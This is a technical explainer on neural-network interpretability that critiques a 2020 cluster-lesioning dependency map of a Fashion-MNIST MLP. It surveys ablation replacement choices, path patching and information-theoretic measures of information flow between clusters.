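The network was one of the team's Fashion-MNIST MLPs, trained with dropout and pruning and divided into ten clusters based on its weights. The team lesioned layer clusters, each the part of a cluster within one layer, rather than whole clusters, because losing any whole cluster would do serious damage and because early and late layers represent different things. They named each layer cluster by layer, then cluster, so 1-5 is the part of cluster 5 in the first hidden layer.

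To lesion a layer cluster, the team set all the weights into its neurons to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on 10,000 test images. (One percentage point is 100 images.) They called a layer cluster important if it met three conditions:

- The loss was more than one point.
- The loss was larger than for each of 100 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.
- The layer cluster held at least 5% of its layer's neurons.

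Nine of the 24 layer clusters qualified:

| Layer cluster | Share of its layer | Loss (points) | Average loss for random sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-0 | 25.0% | 5.5 | 0.34 |
| 1-1 | 12.3% | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 1-3 | 24.5% | 18.7 | 0.37 |
| 1-5 | 31.9% | 10.2 | 0.52 |
| 2-2 | 46.1% | 3.5 | 0.42 |
| 3-2 | 52.7% | 4.3 | −0.19 |
| 3-8 | 23.4% | 1.3 | −0.15 |
| 4-2 | 41.4% | 2.8 | 0.76 |
| 4-9 | 16.0% | 1.4 | 0.19 |

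Removing a random third of the first layer lowers accuracy by half a point, while removing cluster 1-5, which is about the same size, lowers it by ten. But random sets are a weak baseline for this network because dropout silenced a random half of its neurons at every training step. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), MLPs trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of neurons removed exceeded the dropout rate. If a cluster contains near-copies of one detector, as Lange and colleagues found in networks trained with dropout, a lesion removes all the copies together. The large gaps in the table show that the clustering grouped neurons that the rest of the network can't replace, but they don't show that each group has its own function.

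The paper also leaves some doubt about what the lesions did. It first defines a lesion as setting activations to zero, but then describes setting incoming weights to zero and doesn't mention biases. If the biases stayed in place, a neuron with a bias of 0.3 would have had an activation of 0.3 on every image.

### From double lesions to a map

Write ℓ(X) for the loss from lesioning X, and ℓ(X∪Y) for the joint loss from lesioning X and Y together. The conditional importance of Y given X is the extra damage from lesioning Y when X is already off:

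δ(Y, X) = ℓ(X∪Y) − ℓ(X).

Y counts as important conditioned on X if it passes two tests. First, δ(Y, X) must be more than one point. Second, the joint loss must be larger than the loss from lesioning X with any of 50 random sets of neurons, each the same size as Y and from the same layer as Y. The team ran both tests in both directions for all 28 pairs of important layer clusters in different layers.

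The map has an edge between X and Y if at least one of them is unimportant conditioned on the other. The team based this rule on a conjecture about information flow, where X is in the earlier layer. They conjectured that if X stops being important once Y is off, then X sends all its information to Y, and that if Y stops being important once X is off, then all the useful information that reaches Y comes from X. Their reason for the first inference is that if X also sent information elsewhere, losing X would still disturb other parts of the network and reduce accuracy. Seventeen of the 28 pairs have an edge.

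### When the conjecture holds

The toy network from the earlier sections, with its weights of 0.9 within each half and 0.1 between the halves, shows why the idea is attractive. Treat the activation of A3 as the output:

| Lesioned | Loss in A3 |
|---|---|
| A1 | 82% |
| A2 | 90% |
| B2 | 10% |
| A1 and A2 | 91% |
| A1 and B2 | 91% |

Switching off A1 and A2 together removes 91% of A3's activation, and so does switching off A1 and B2 together. For A1 and A2, the joint loss is far below the sum of their single losses, 172%, because 81% of A3's activation comes along paths that run through both clusters, and adding the single losses counts that part twice (82 + 90 − 81 = 91). Only 1% comes along paths through both A1 and B2, so their joint loss is almost equal to the sum of their single losses (82 + 10 − 1 = 91).

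The difference between the joint loss and the sum is called the interaction:

I(X, Y) = ℓ(X∪Y) − ℓ(X) − ℓ(Y).

In the toy network, where ReLU changes nothing, the interaction equals minus the signal that passes through both clusters. It also equals the change in Y's importance when X is removed, δ(Y, X) − ℓ(Y), and the change in X's importance when Y is removed. The interaction is therefore symmetric, and the direction of an arrow from X to Y comes only from the order of the layers.

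In a trained network, ReLU does change things, and accuracy is a coarse measure because each image is simply right or wrong. Four simple relations between clusters still suggest different joint losses:

| Relation | Expected joint loss |
|---|---|
| Serial dependence: X does all its useful work through Y, or Y gets all its useful input from X | About the larger single loss |
| Independence: X and Y matter for different images | About the sum |
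| Redundancy: X and Y both do a job that either could do alone | Far above the sum, with both single losses small |
| Backup: Y takes over only when X fails | Far above the sum, with Y's single loss near zero |

It is risky to read the table from right to left, inferring how two clusters are connected from their joint loss. Suppose a network needs two features to recognise coats, one computed in X and the other in Y, and no signal passes between X and Y. Switching off either cluster makes the network fail on every coat, so switching off both does no further damage. The joint loss equals the larger single loss, as it would in a chain.

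### Five pairs from the Fashion-MNIST network

The next table gives the losses for five of the 28 pairs, in points of accuracy. X is the layer cluster named first.

| Pair | ℓ(X) | ℓ(Y) | Sum | Joint loss | δ(X, Y) | δ(Y, X) | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-5 and 2-2 | 10.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 1-0 and 2-2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 16.6 | 14.6 | No |
| 2-2 and 4-2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | Yes |
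| 3-2 and 4-2 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 24.2 | 21.4 | 19.9 | Yes |
| 3-8 and 4-9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | Yes |

The rule was made for pairs like 1-5 and 2-2. With 1-5 off, lesioning 2-2 lowers the score by only another 0.2 points, so 2-2 may get nearly all its useful input from 1-5. Lesioning 1-5 with 2-2 off still lowers the score by 7.0 points, so 1-5 must also feed other neurons. This reading is reasonable, but the numbers would also fit if, as in the coat example, the images that need 2-2 also need 1-5 for separate reasons.

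The rule puts no edge between clusters 1-0 and 2-2 on the map because each is still important when the other is off. Yet lesioning 2-2 lowers performance by 3.5 points when 1-0 is working and by 14.6 when it isn't. If dependence includes how much a cluster's usefulness depends on whether another is working, these two are among the most strongly dependent pairs in the network.

The joint loss for 2-2 and 4-2 is what we would expect if they were independent, but the rule does draw an edge between them. Both conditional importances are well above one point, so both must have failed the other test, meaning at least one of the 50 random sets did as much damage. That result reflects how 4-2 compares with other neurons in its layer and is very little evidence of where 4-2 gets its information.

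Lesioning 3-8 and 4-9 together does less damage than lesioning either alone. When only one is lesioned, the other may send misleading signals, so silencing it too helps. The difference is only about 20 to 30 images, though.

### What a failed significance test means

The problem is worst for the pair 3-2 and 4-2. When 3-2 is off, lesioning 4-2 causes a further loss of 19.9 points, yet 4-2 appears as unimportant on the map because lesioning at least one random set of the same size was just as harmful. With more than half of the third layer gone, the network can probably no longer tolerate losing 41% of the fourth, whichever neurons are removed.

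The edges among 2-2, 3-2 and 4-2 all come from failed comparisons with random sets. The team took these edges as a good sign, since the parts of a single cluster should pass information to one another. But each conditional importance is at least 2.8 points, and if one part worked mainly through another, their joint loss would be below the sum of their separate losses, which is not the case for any of the three pairs.

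The same is true of much of the rest of the map. Seven of the 17 edges have a conditional importance below one point in at least one direction. The only evidence for another eight is the comparison with random sets. The last two are too close to the one-point threshold to classify from the rounded figures.

The comparison is also strict, because a layer cluster has to do more damage than all 50 random sets. A cluster that is truly more damaging than 97% of random sets would pass only 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Each failure creates an edge, so the map will tend to have too many. Drawing 500 random sets instead of 50 would make the test stricter and add even more edges, although a larger sample should make the result more accurate.

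Showing that an effect is negligible requires a test designed for that purpose. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) used an equivalence test when lesioning blocks of image networks. It set a margin of 0.10 points and accepted an effect as practically zero only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay inside that margin. Under such a rule, a noisy result for 4-2 would count as undecided and would not add an edge.

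### When the joint loss exceeds the sum

In 13 of the 28 pairs, switching off both clusters together causes a loss more than a point greater than the sum of the losses from switching off each one alone. The rule does not account for this excess, but more recent work focuses on it.

Much of that work concerns language models and a task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three attention heads (components that move information between words) are largely responsible for writing the correct name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage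 as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much a component's effect grows when another set of components is removed. In our notation, this growth is δ(Y, X) − ℓ(Y), which is the interaction when losses are measured in accuracy. Their score instead compares the size of changes in the model's whole output. That score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the original heads.

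In the 2020 figures, the importance of cluster 2-2 rises by 11.1 points when 1-0 is switched off, which suggests that 2-2 partly makes up for the loss of 1-0. Its importance falls by 3.3 points when 1-5 is switched off, which suggests that it works mainly with input from 1-5. The 2020 map has an edge between 2-2 and 1-5 but none between 2-2 and 1-0. A map that labeled each edge with the signed change in importance would show both relationships.

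Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every measure taken one component at a time in the intact model. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly concludes that a lesion without effect is not by itself evidence that a component is unimportant. The 2020 map includes only layer clusters that were important on their own, so it would have excluded a perfect backup from the double lesions. Cluster 2-8 is one candidate for retesting, because it holds 24% of its layer and lesioning it alone causes a loss of 0.6 points.

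Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup components are already active before the main component fails, contrary to the usual account that they switch on only when it is lost. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, found the one or two neurons in each that carried much of the answer, and gradually weakened the signal in those neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 responded, and their contributions changed roughly in proportion to the signal. A component that switched on only after a failure would have shown no change at first and then a sudden jump. Most of the 68 had been opposing the main neurons in the intact model, so weakening the main signal also weakened the opposition.

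The evidence covers only one task and one answer position, but it affects how dependency maps can be read. If Y opposes the answer because of what it receives from X, switching off X also removes that opposition, so the loss from switching off X alone is smaller. The joint loss then exceeds the sum of the two single losses, even though Y gets its signal directly from X. An excess can therefore come from a real connection between two clusters as well as from two clusters that can stand in for each other.

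The word "redundancy" is also confusing because it can describe two opposite patterns. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes earlier tests on a network trained on cell data, in which the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects for all 20 pairs of features, with a median ratio of 0.74. It calls this redundancy because the two effects overlap. Many people would also call two components redundant if they can replace each other, but in that case the joint effect is larger than the sum.

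An excess may also have little to do with what the two parts compute, because two large disturbances together can be more than a network tolerates. Kousar and Zia tested this in MambaVision, a family of image networks built from two types of block. In the smallest model, removing all six blocks of one type caused a loss 3.7 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. For the other type, the ratio was 7.0. As a control, they added disturbances of exactly the same size but with the channels shuffled, so that the disturbances no longer matched what the blocks had computed. When they shuffled every block in a stage of the network in the same way, to preserve how the disturbances lined up, the ratios were only 1.6 and 2.5. So for whole groups, most of the excess came from losing what the blocks had computed.

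The result was different for pairs of clusters. Kousar and Zia ran the same control on the four pairs with the strongest interactions, and in three of them the shuffled disturbances compounded about as much as the real lesions.

This is a reason for caution about the 20.1 points for 1-0 and 2-2, because the 2020 team's random sets matched each layer cluster in number of neurons but not in the size of the disturbance. MambaVision's blocks differ from clusters in an MLP, and the excess for 1-0 and 2-2 is large, so it may well remain under a stricter control. But the published losses can't show whether the two clusters compensate for each other or whether the network just can't tolerate both disturbances at once.

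A map of pairs leaves out interactions among three or more components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss from lesioning a set is the sum of the losses from lesioning each component alone, plus an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on. In GPT-2 small, replacing the activity of all 144 attention heads damaged the name task less than replacing the activity of only the 26 heads known to perform it.

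### What to put in place of the activity

All the losses so far also depend on what the lesion writes over the cluster's activity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value from the model's point of view. There are several alternatives:

| Replacement | What later layers receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No activity | May be a value the neuron rarely or never takes |
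| Mean | The neuron's average over a dataset | May be a value between two common ones |
| Resample | The neuron's activity on another input | Carries information about the wrong input |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Requires a search for every lesion |

An activation can be split into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing an activation removes both parts, while replacing it with its mean removes only the deviation. If A1 in the toy network has an activation of 1 on every input, zeroing it reduces A3's activation by 82%, but replacing it with its mean changes nothing. Both results are correct, because the network needs A1's constant output even though that output carries no information about the input.

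Setting a neuron to zero can even insert false evidence. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to zero on a true statement moves it past the value for "false" instead of removing the signal. On a false statement, it makes the signal stronger. Ahmad and colleagues put all such replacements on one scale, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. In this example, zeroing gives −2 on true statements and +2 on false ones. The experimenter chooses the value zero, but its position on this scale depends on the data.

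Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least damage. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, the damage from this constant was 11% of the damage from zeroing, 33% of that from using the mean, and 18% of that from resampling. Since all four methods remove the same information, the difference must be spoofing. Most of the damage measured by a standard lesion on this task therefore came from the replacement value.

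Morcos and colleagues, however, found that fixing neurons at their mean did more damage in their image networks than setting them to zero, so they used zero throughout. One likely reason is that many ReLU neurons are off for most images. If a neuron is off nine times out of ten, setting it to zero usually changes nothing, but setting it to its mean changes its value every time. Resampling disturbs the network more than using the mean does because, as Kousar and Zia note, the gap between two random activations is typically about √2 times the gap between one activation and the mean.

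How much the choice between zero and mean lesions matters depends on the model and the question. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the losses from the two kinds of lesion were correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five language models whose units have average activations near zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often clearly nonzero. A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, so its average is above zero unless it is always off. The Fashion-MNIST network is therefore more likely to resemble GPT-2 in this respect.

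Large differences between lesion effects tend to persist when the lesioning method changes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested three ways of replacing the activations of lesioned neurons in a 32-billion-parameter model. For one domain, setting its neurons' activations to zero lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on that domain's tasks and 0.7 points on other tasks. Replacing the activations with their mean lowered accuracy by 6.2 and 0.6 points, respectively.

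Experiments that keep one set of components and replace everything else are far more sensitive to the replacement method. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the three standard methods gave results within seven points of one another when they removed the chosen components. When the experiment kept only those components, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases if the rest were set to zero, 5% if they were set to their mean values and 3% if they were given resampled values. Zeroing had the highest rate partly because it also removed components that opposed the prediction.

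A joint loss lies somewhere between these cases, because the first lesion has already disturbed the network when the second is made. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a head's interaction with the rest of the model grows as the replacement moves its activation further from normal. The interaction vanishes if the later layers respond linearly over that range. Zeroing half a layer moves many activations far from normal, so a gentler replacement might well reduce the 11-point excess for 1-0 and 2-2. Repeating the 28 double lesions with mean and with resampled activity would show which interactions depend on the choice of zero, and would take little compute on a network this small.

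### Cutting connections instead of clusters

Lesioning X changes what reaches every later neuron, so it measures X's total effect. The conjecture behind the 2020 map concerns only the signals passing between X and Y. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates the difference with a diagram in which A affects B both directly and through C. Changing A shows its total effect on B, while changing only the value that passes from A to B shows the direct effect.

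The connection from cluster X to cluster Y is easy to cut when the two are in adjacent layers of an MLP. The total input to Y's neurons before ReLU is W_X h_X + W_R h_R + b, where h_X is the activity of X, h_R is the activity of the rest of X's layer, and W_X and W_R are the corresponding weights. Replacing h_X in this sum alone cuts the connection, while every other neuron in Y's layer still receives X's real activity. In the toy network, cutting A1 off from A2 reduces A3's activation by 81%, and cutting A1 off from B2 reduces it by 1%. These add up to the 82% reduction from lesioning A1.

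Clusters in layers further apart, such as 2-2 and 4-2, have no direct connections in an MLP, so the experimenter has to choose a route. The general method is path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended to any set of routes through a network. To test the route from 2-2 through 3-2 to 4-2, one would:

1. Run the network on an image and record all its activations.
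2. Replace the activity of 2-2, for example with its activity on another image, and recompute only 3-2.
3. Give this new version of 3-2's activity to 4-2 alone, leave all other inputs as recorded, and compute the rest of the network from there.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends path patching to determine whether two components interact directly or through a third, because replacing whole components doesn't distinguish the two cases.

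Such cuts could test both halves of the 2020 conjecture, but the team ran neither test. If 2-2 gets all its useful input from 1-5, then replacing its input from all other first-layer neurons should hardly affect accuracy. If a cluster sends all its useful output to one successor, then cutting its connections to the rest of the next layer should do no harm.

Claims that information takes a single route have done poorly in tests of this kind. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a two-layer language model with induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. A well-known minimal account holds that the signal determining where these heads attend comes through one particular head in the first layer. That hypothesis scored 53% on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter and 100% is a perfect match to the model's loss on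 every example. Combining it with two similar claims about the heads' other inputs lowered the score to 28%, and adding further routes raised it to 49%.

Testing components instead of connections can hide failures like these. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from five language models. They tested each circuit first with only the connections that the search had selected, and then with every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 points higher in the second test, so a circuit could pass it with the right components but a badly incomplete set of connections. The 2020 map has the same weakness, because the team lesioned only clusters but drew conclusions about the connections between them.

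## Measuring information flow between clusters

The conjecture behind the 2020 dependency map was that one cluster might send all its information to another, or get all its useful information from it. But the team measured only losses of accuracy. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication channels, measures information in bits. Several teams have used it to map the flow of information inside trained networks.

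### Bits shared between neurons

The entropy of X is the uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, two independent flips have 2 bits, and a neuron that never changes has 0. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

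I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z. The chain rule connects them: I(X, Z; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y | Z).

Suppose two neurons, u and v, are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a neuron in the next layer computes y = ReLU(u + v − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. Since y is 1 a quarter of the time, its entropy is 0.811 bits. If u is 0, y must be 0, and if u is 1, y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing u therefore leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits about y, so I(u; y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Knowing v alone also leaves 0.5 bits, and learning u as well removes them, so I(u; y | v) = 0.5 bits. By the chain rule, u and v together give 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits about y, which is its full entropy.

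Conditioning can also lower mutual information. If two clusters both copy u, they share 1 bit, but this falls to zero after conditioning on u. Conditional mutual information therefore generalizes the partial correlation discussed earlier.

### What later layers can know

The data processing inequality implies that if each layer computes its activity only from the layer before, no layer can hold more information about the input than the previous one. In the example, y holds 0.811 of the 2 bits in u and v, so a later layer that receives only y can hold at most 0.811 bits about them, however it is trained.

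Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, builds a theory of whole layers on this inequality. It divides the information in the input into four parts, according to whether it is relevant to the target and whether the layers so far have kept it. If the target in our example is u, the 2 bits divide like this:

| | Kept in y | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the target | 0.311 | 0.689 |
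| Irrelevant | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both amounts in the "kept" column can only fall with depth. A well-trained network should remove most of the irrelevant information but little of the relevant information. The article is theoretical, with experiments still in progress, and does not discuss clusters.

The inequality doesn't apply to clusters in the same way, because a cluster gets input from several others. In the toy network from the earlier sections, with weights of 0.9 within each half and 0.1 between the halves, suppose the totals of A1 and B1 follow independent bell curves of equal width. A neuron in A2 then shares 0.009 bits with the total of B1, and a neuron in A3 shares 0.034 bits with it. The A3 neuron shares more because it also receives B1's signal through B2. A dependency map can therefore show information about an early cluster growing along a chain of later clusters without violating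 the inequality.

### Infinite answers and how to avoid them

These calculations work because the neurons take few values or because other clusters act as noise. Mutual information between a continuous input and a layer fully determined by that input is usually infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this by dividing the output's range into n equally likely cells. Knowing the input then gives log₂ n bits about the output, and n has no upper limit. The result covers the common activation functions listed in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), including tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU.

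On a finite dataset, the mutual information is finite but uninformative. If each of 10,000 images produces a unique pattern of activity in cluster X and a unique pattern in cluster Y, either pattern identifies the image. The two clusters then share log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, and so does every other such pair. The resulting map would have equally thick edges everywhere, even between clusters in the same layer.

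Early studies avoided this by binning, or sorting each activation into a few ranges, but the result then depends on the choice of bins. Suppose the first-layer neurons of the toy network are each 0 or 1 at random. The activation of a neuron in A2 is 0.9 times the number of active neurons in A1 plus 0.1 times the number in B1. All nine possible values differ, so the exact activation reveals both numbers and gives 1.5 bits about each of the two clusters, as if the strong and weak connections were equal. Rounding the activation to the nearest whole number leaves 1.5 bits about A1 and none about B1. Neither result matches the 90% and 10% shares of weight.

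Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that binned estimates actually measure how closely a layer's activity patterns bunch together for different inputs. In a small network with 4,096 possible inputs, the estimates for every layer approached the maximum of 12 bits as the bins shrank. Coarse bins don't necessarily prevent this in a wide network. In a CNN trained on MNIST digits, estimates with two bins per neuron were still near the maximum for 10,000 images, in every layer and throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues also point out that a narrower layer can keep essentially all the information in fine variations of its activity, so narrowing forces a loss only if precision is limited. This qualifies Armano's suggestion that later layers lose information because they have fewer neurons.

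They added random noise to every hidden neuron during both training and measurement to make the mutual information finite. The CNN made about 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5, so a little noise barely affects accuracy. But the measured information now depends partly on the noise level. For a bell-curve signal with a standard deviation of 1, reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the information from 3.3 to 6.6 bits. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) similarly warns that estimates with additive noise still largely reflect geometry.

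A cleaner solution is to train a network whose activations can take only a few values. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes exact mutual information in such networks. The limited precision is part of the network rather than a choice the analyst makes afterwards. However, the result applies only to that network, not to an ordinary one trained on the same task.

### Neural Information Flow

*On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Davis, Bhatt and colleagues, 2019) uses mutual information to turn a trained network into a weighted graph. Its method, Neural Information Flow (NIF), computes the strength of each link between neurons in successive layers from the network's activations on a dataset. For a CNN, NIF averages each channel over positions after the first layer. Standard community detection can then divide the graph into clusters.

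The score for input i and neuron k is

NIF = I(X; Q_k) − β Σ I(X_i; X_j),

where X is the whole input, X_i is one part of it, Q_k is the neuron's activation, and the sum runs over the inputs numbered before i. The first term measures relevance. The second subtracts overlap between inputs, with β set to 0.0005. To score an input's total influence on an output, the method uses path products like those of Patil and colleagues, with link strengths in place of weights.

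The formula has two flaws as printed. Its first term is the same for every input, and its second depends on the order in which the analyst numbers the inputs. The first term is also typically infinite for continuous activity, because the whole input determines Q_k. An estimator will still return a finite number, but that number may depend more on the estimator than on the network.

The team tested NIF on networks that classified iris flowers and banknotes with over 96% accuracy. In the final hidden layer of one iris network, only three of the five neurons were central to the graph, because ReLU held the others at zero. Removing weights with low NIF scores reduced accuracy only slightly at first, but accuracy eventually fell to about 33%, the level expected from guessing among three species. This only weakly supports the measure, because the removals included neurons that were always zero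 and could not affect the output.

A further test on an MNIST network suggests the opposite. Davis and colleagues compared NIF's scores for the inputs with raw mutual information and got a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 1.0 (p = 0.011), which they read as a match. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 1.0 means the two sets of values don't overlap. Integrated gradients, an older way of scoring inputs, came much closer to mutual information, with a statistic of 0.25.

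### Two clusters that are informative only together

Even perfect estimates for every pair of clusters would miss the dependency in the XOR network from the first section, whose output is 1 when exactly one of u and v is on. If u and v stand for two clusters, the amounts are:

| What one learns | Information about the output |
|---|---|
| u alone | 0 bits |
| v alone | 0 bits |
| u and v together | 1 bit |
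| u, when v is already known | 1 bit |

A pairwise map would join neither cluster to the output, and more data would not help, because both pairwise values really are zero.

A map of neighbouring layers can sometimes recover the route. The XOR network has a hidden neuron p whose activation is proportional to u + v. It shares 0.5 bits with u and 1 bit with the output, so the map shows a path from u through p to the output. The map would not show this path if the analyst left out p's layer or recorded only layers where the signal was still spread over two clusters.

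### Following one message

*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) starts from the requirement that information about a message can't vanish from a network and later reappear. Measuring the information in each connection separately can violate this requirement. Suppose the message is M, one neuron carries a random bit Z, and another carries M XOR Z. Neither neuron alone carries any information about M, yet a later neuron can recover M from both.

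Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) adapted the theory to trained networks in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*. They define a neuron V's flow about a message M as the largest value of I(M; V | S) over all sets S of neurons in its layer, including the empty set. In the XOR case, u and v each have 1 bit of flow about the output. The total is 2 bits for a 1-bit message, so the flows don't divide the information between neurons. For a connection, they multiplied the neuron's flow by the absolute value of the connection's weight, a method they describe as heuristic.

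They estimated flow by training classifiers to predict the message from sets of neurons. If a message has two equally likely values and a classifier predicts it correctly 90% of the time, the neurons it uses hold at least 0.53 bits of information about the message. They then estimated conditional information by subtracting one such estimate from another. This difference is not a guaranteed minimum, because the two estimates may be too low by different amounts.

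Their experiments concerned fairness. One message was the correct label, and the other was a protected attribute, such as sex, that the network should not use. They trained 100 small networks, each with one hidden layer of three neurons, on artificial data and removed connections one at a time. Removing a connection with more flow about a message tended to reduce the output's dependence on that message more, though the effect varied widely. When they gradually weakened connections or neurons with a high ratio of attribute flow to label flow, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy fell by 2.

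Flow and effect match partly by construction, because a connection with a tiny weight has both a low score and little influence. The match was weaker in larger networks. In networks with five hidden layers of six neurons, trained on MNIST digits, a linear fit was very poor, and correlations were low and not consistently significant. Single connections probably matter little in networks of that size, which is a reason to try whole clusters.

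Venkatesh and colleagues give two examples in which information flow does not match causal effect. A neuron can hold a lot of information about M but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. A neuron can also act as a gate, which may carry no information about M yet switch off a later neuron that does, so removing the gate changes how the output depends on M. Flow about a message is therefore an association that is useful for choosing where to intervene, and the removals provided the causal evidence.

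### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Partial information decomposition splits the information that two clusters hold about a target into four parts: redundant information, which is available from either cluster alone; information unique to the first cluster; information unique to the second; and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. In the XOR network, the one bit of information about the output is entirely synergistic. If both clusters copied the output instead, that bit would be entirely redundant.

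In most cases, mutual information can't determine the four parts (redundancy, synergy and the information unique to each cluster), because it supplies only three numbers, one for each cluster alone and one for both together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains that a definition of redundancy must be added because classical information theory lacks one. For y = ReLU(u + v − 1), u and v each give 0.311 bits about y and together give 0.811, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits, but redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.311. One common choice, which *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes, sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts that the two clusters give alone. In this example, that gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 of synergy, even though u and v are independent.

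Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, applied the decomposition to an MNIST network with three hidden layers of five neurons, whose neurons could take only eight values. Their measure is the average number of neurons one must observe together to get a piece of information about the correct digit. It is 1 if all the information is available from single neurons, and 1.89 for an XOR of two neurons under their definition of redundancy. Across 20 runs, with an average accuracy of 95.1% on new images, the measure fell from layer to layer and over training. It approached 1 in the last layers of a CNN trained on CIFAR-10.

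Pairwise maps may therefore miss less about the label in late layers than the XOR case suggests. However, Ehrlich and colleagues also split the information in a different way for comparison, and found no steady fall from layer to layer. Both measures concern only the label, so two clusters could still combine synergistically to determine what a third cluster does.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) combined such measures with interventions in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They recorded the size of each attention head's output while language models wrote responses of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Pairs of heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. In the one model they followed during training, this pattern was absent at the start. Adding noise to the most synergistic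 quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than did adding noise to random or redundant heads.

The intervention shows that those heads matter, but not that they matter because of synergy. Most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, which may be more important for other reasons, so a comparison with random heads from the same layers would be more informative. In the same study, the graph of redundant links was more modular than the graph of synergistic links, so clusters built from shared activity may reveal redundant links and obscure synergistic ones.

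### Randomising the inputs

Researchers measure effective information by intervening on a system rather than just observing it. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) traces the measure to work on the causal influence of one subset of a system on another. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, adapted it to neural networks. They set every neuron in a layer to independent random values, sorted the activations into bins, and measured the mutual information between that layer and the next. The method needs the trained weights and activation functions but no dataset, and it gives a value in bits for each pair of neighbouring layers.

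Like the interventions discussed earlier, this rules out a common cause. It therefore supports a causal claim, which the other measures in this section can't do by themselves:

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIF | Activations on a dataset | A strength for each link | Association |
| Flow about a message | Activations and the message for each input | A flow for each neuron or connection | Association |
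| Partial information decomposition | Activations and a target | Redundant, unique and synergistic bits | Association |
| Effective information | A trained network and random activity | Bits that one layer transmits to the next | Causal, for random activity |

The random activity used in the last entry can include patterns that no real image produces, so a strong effect in this test might never occur in normal use. Lesions that set neurons to unusual values have the same problem.

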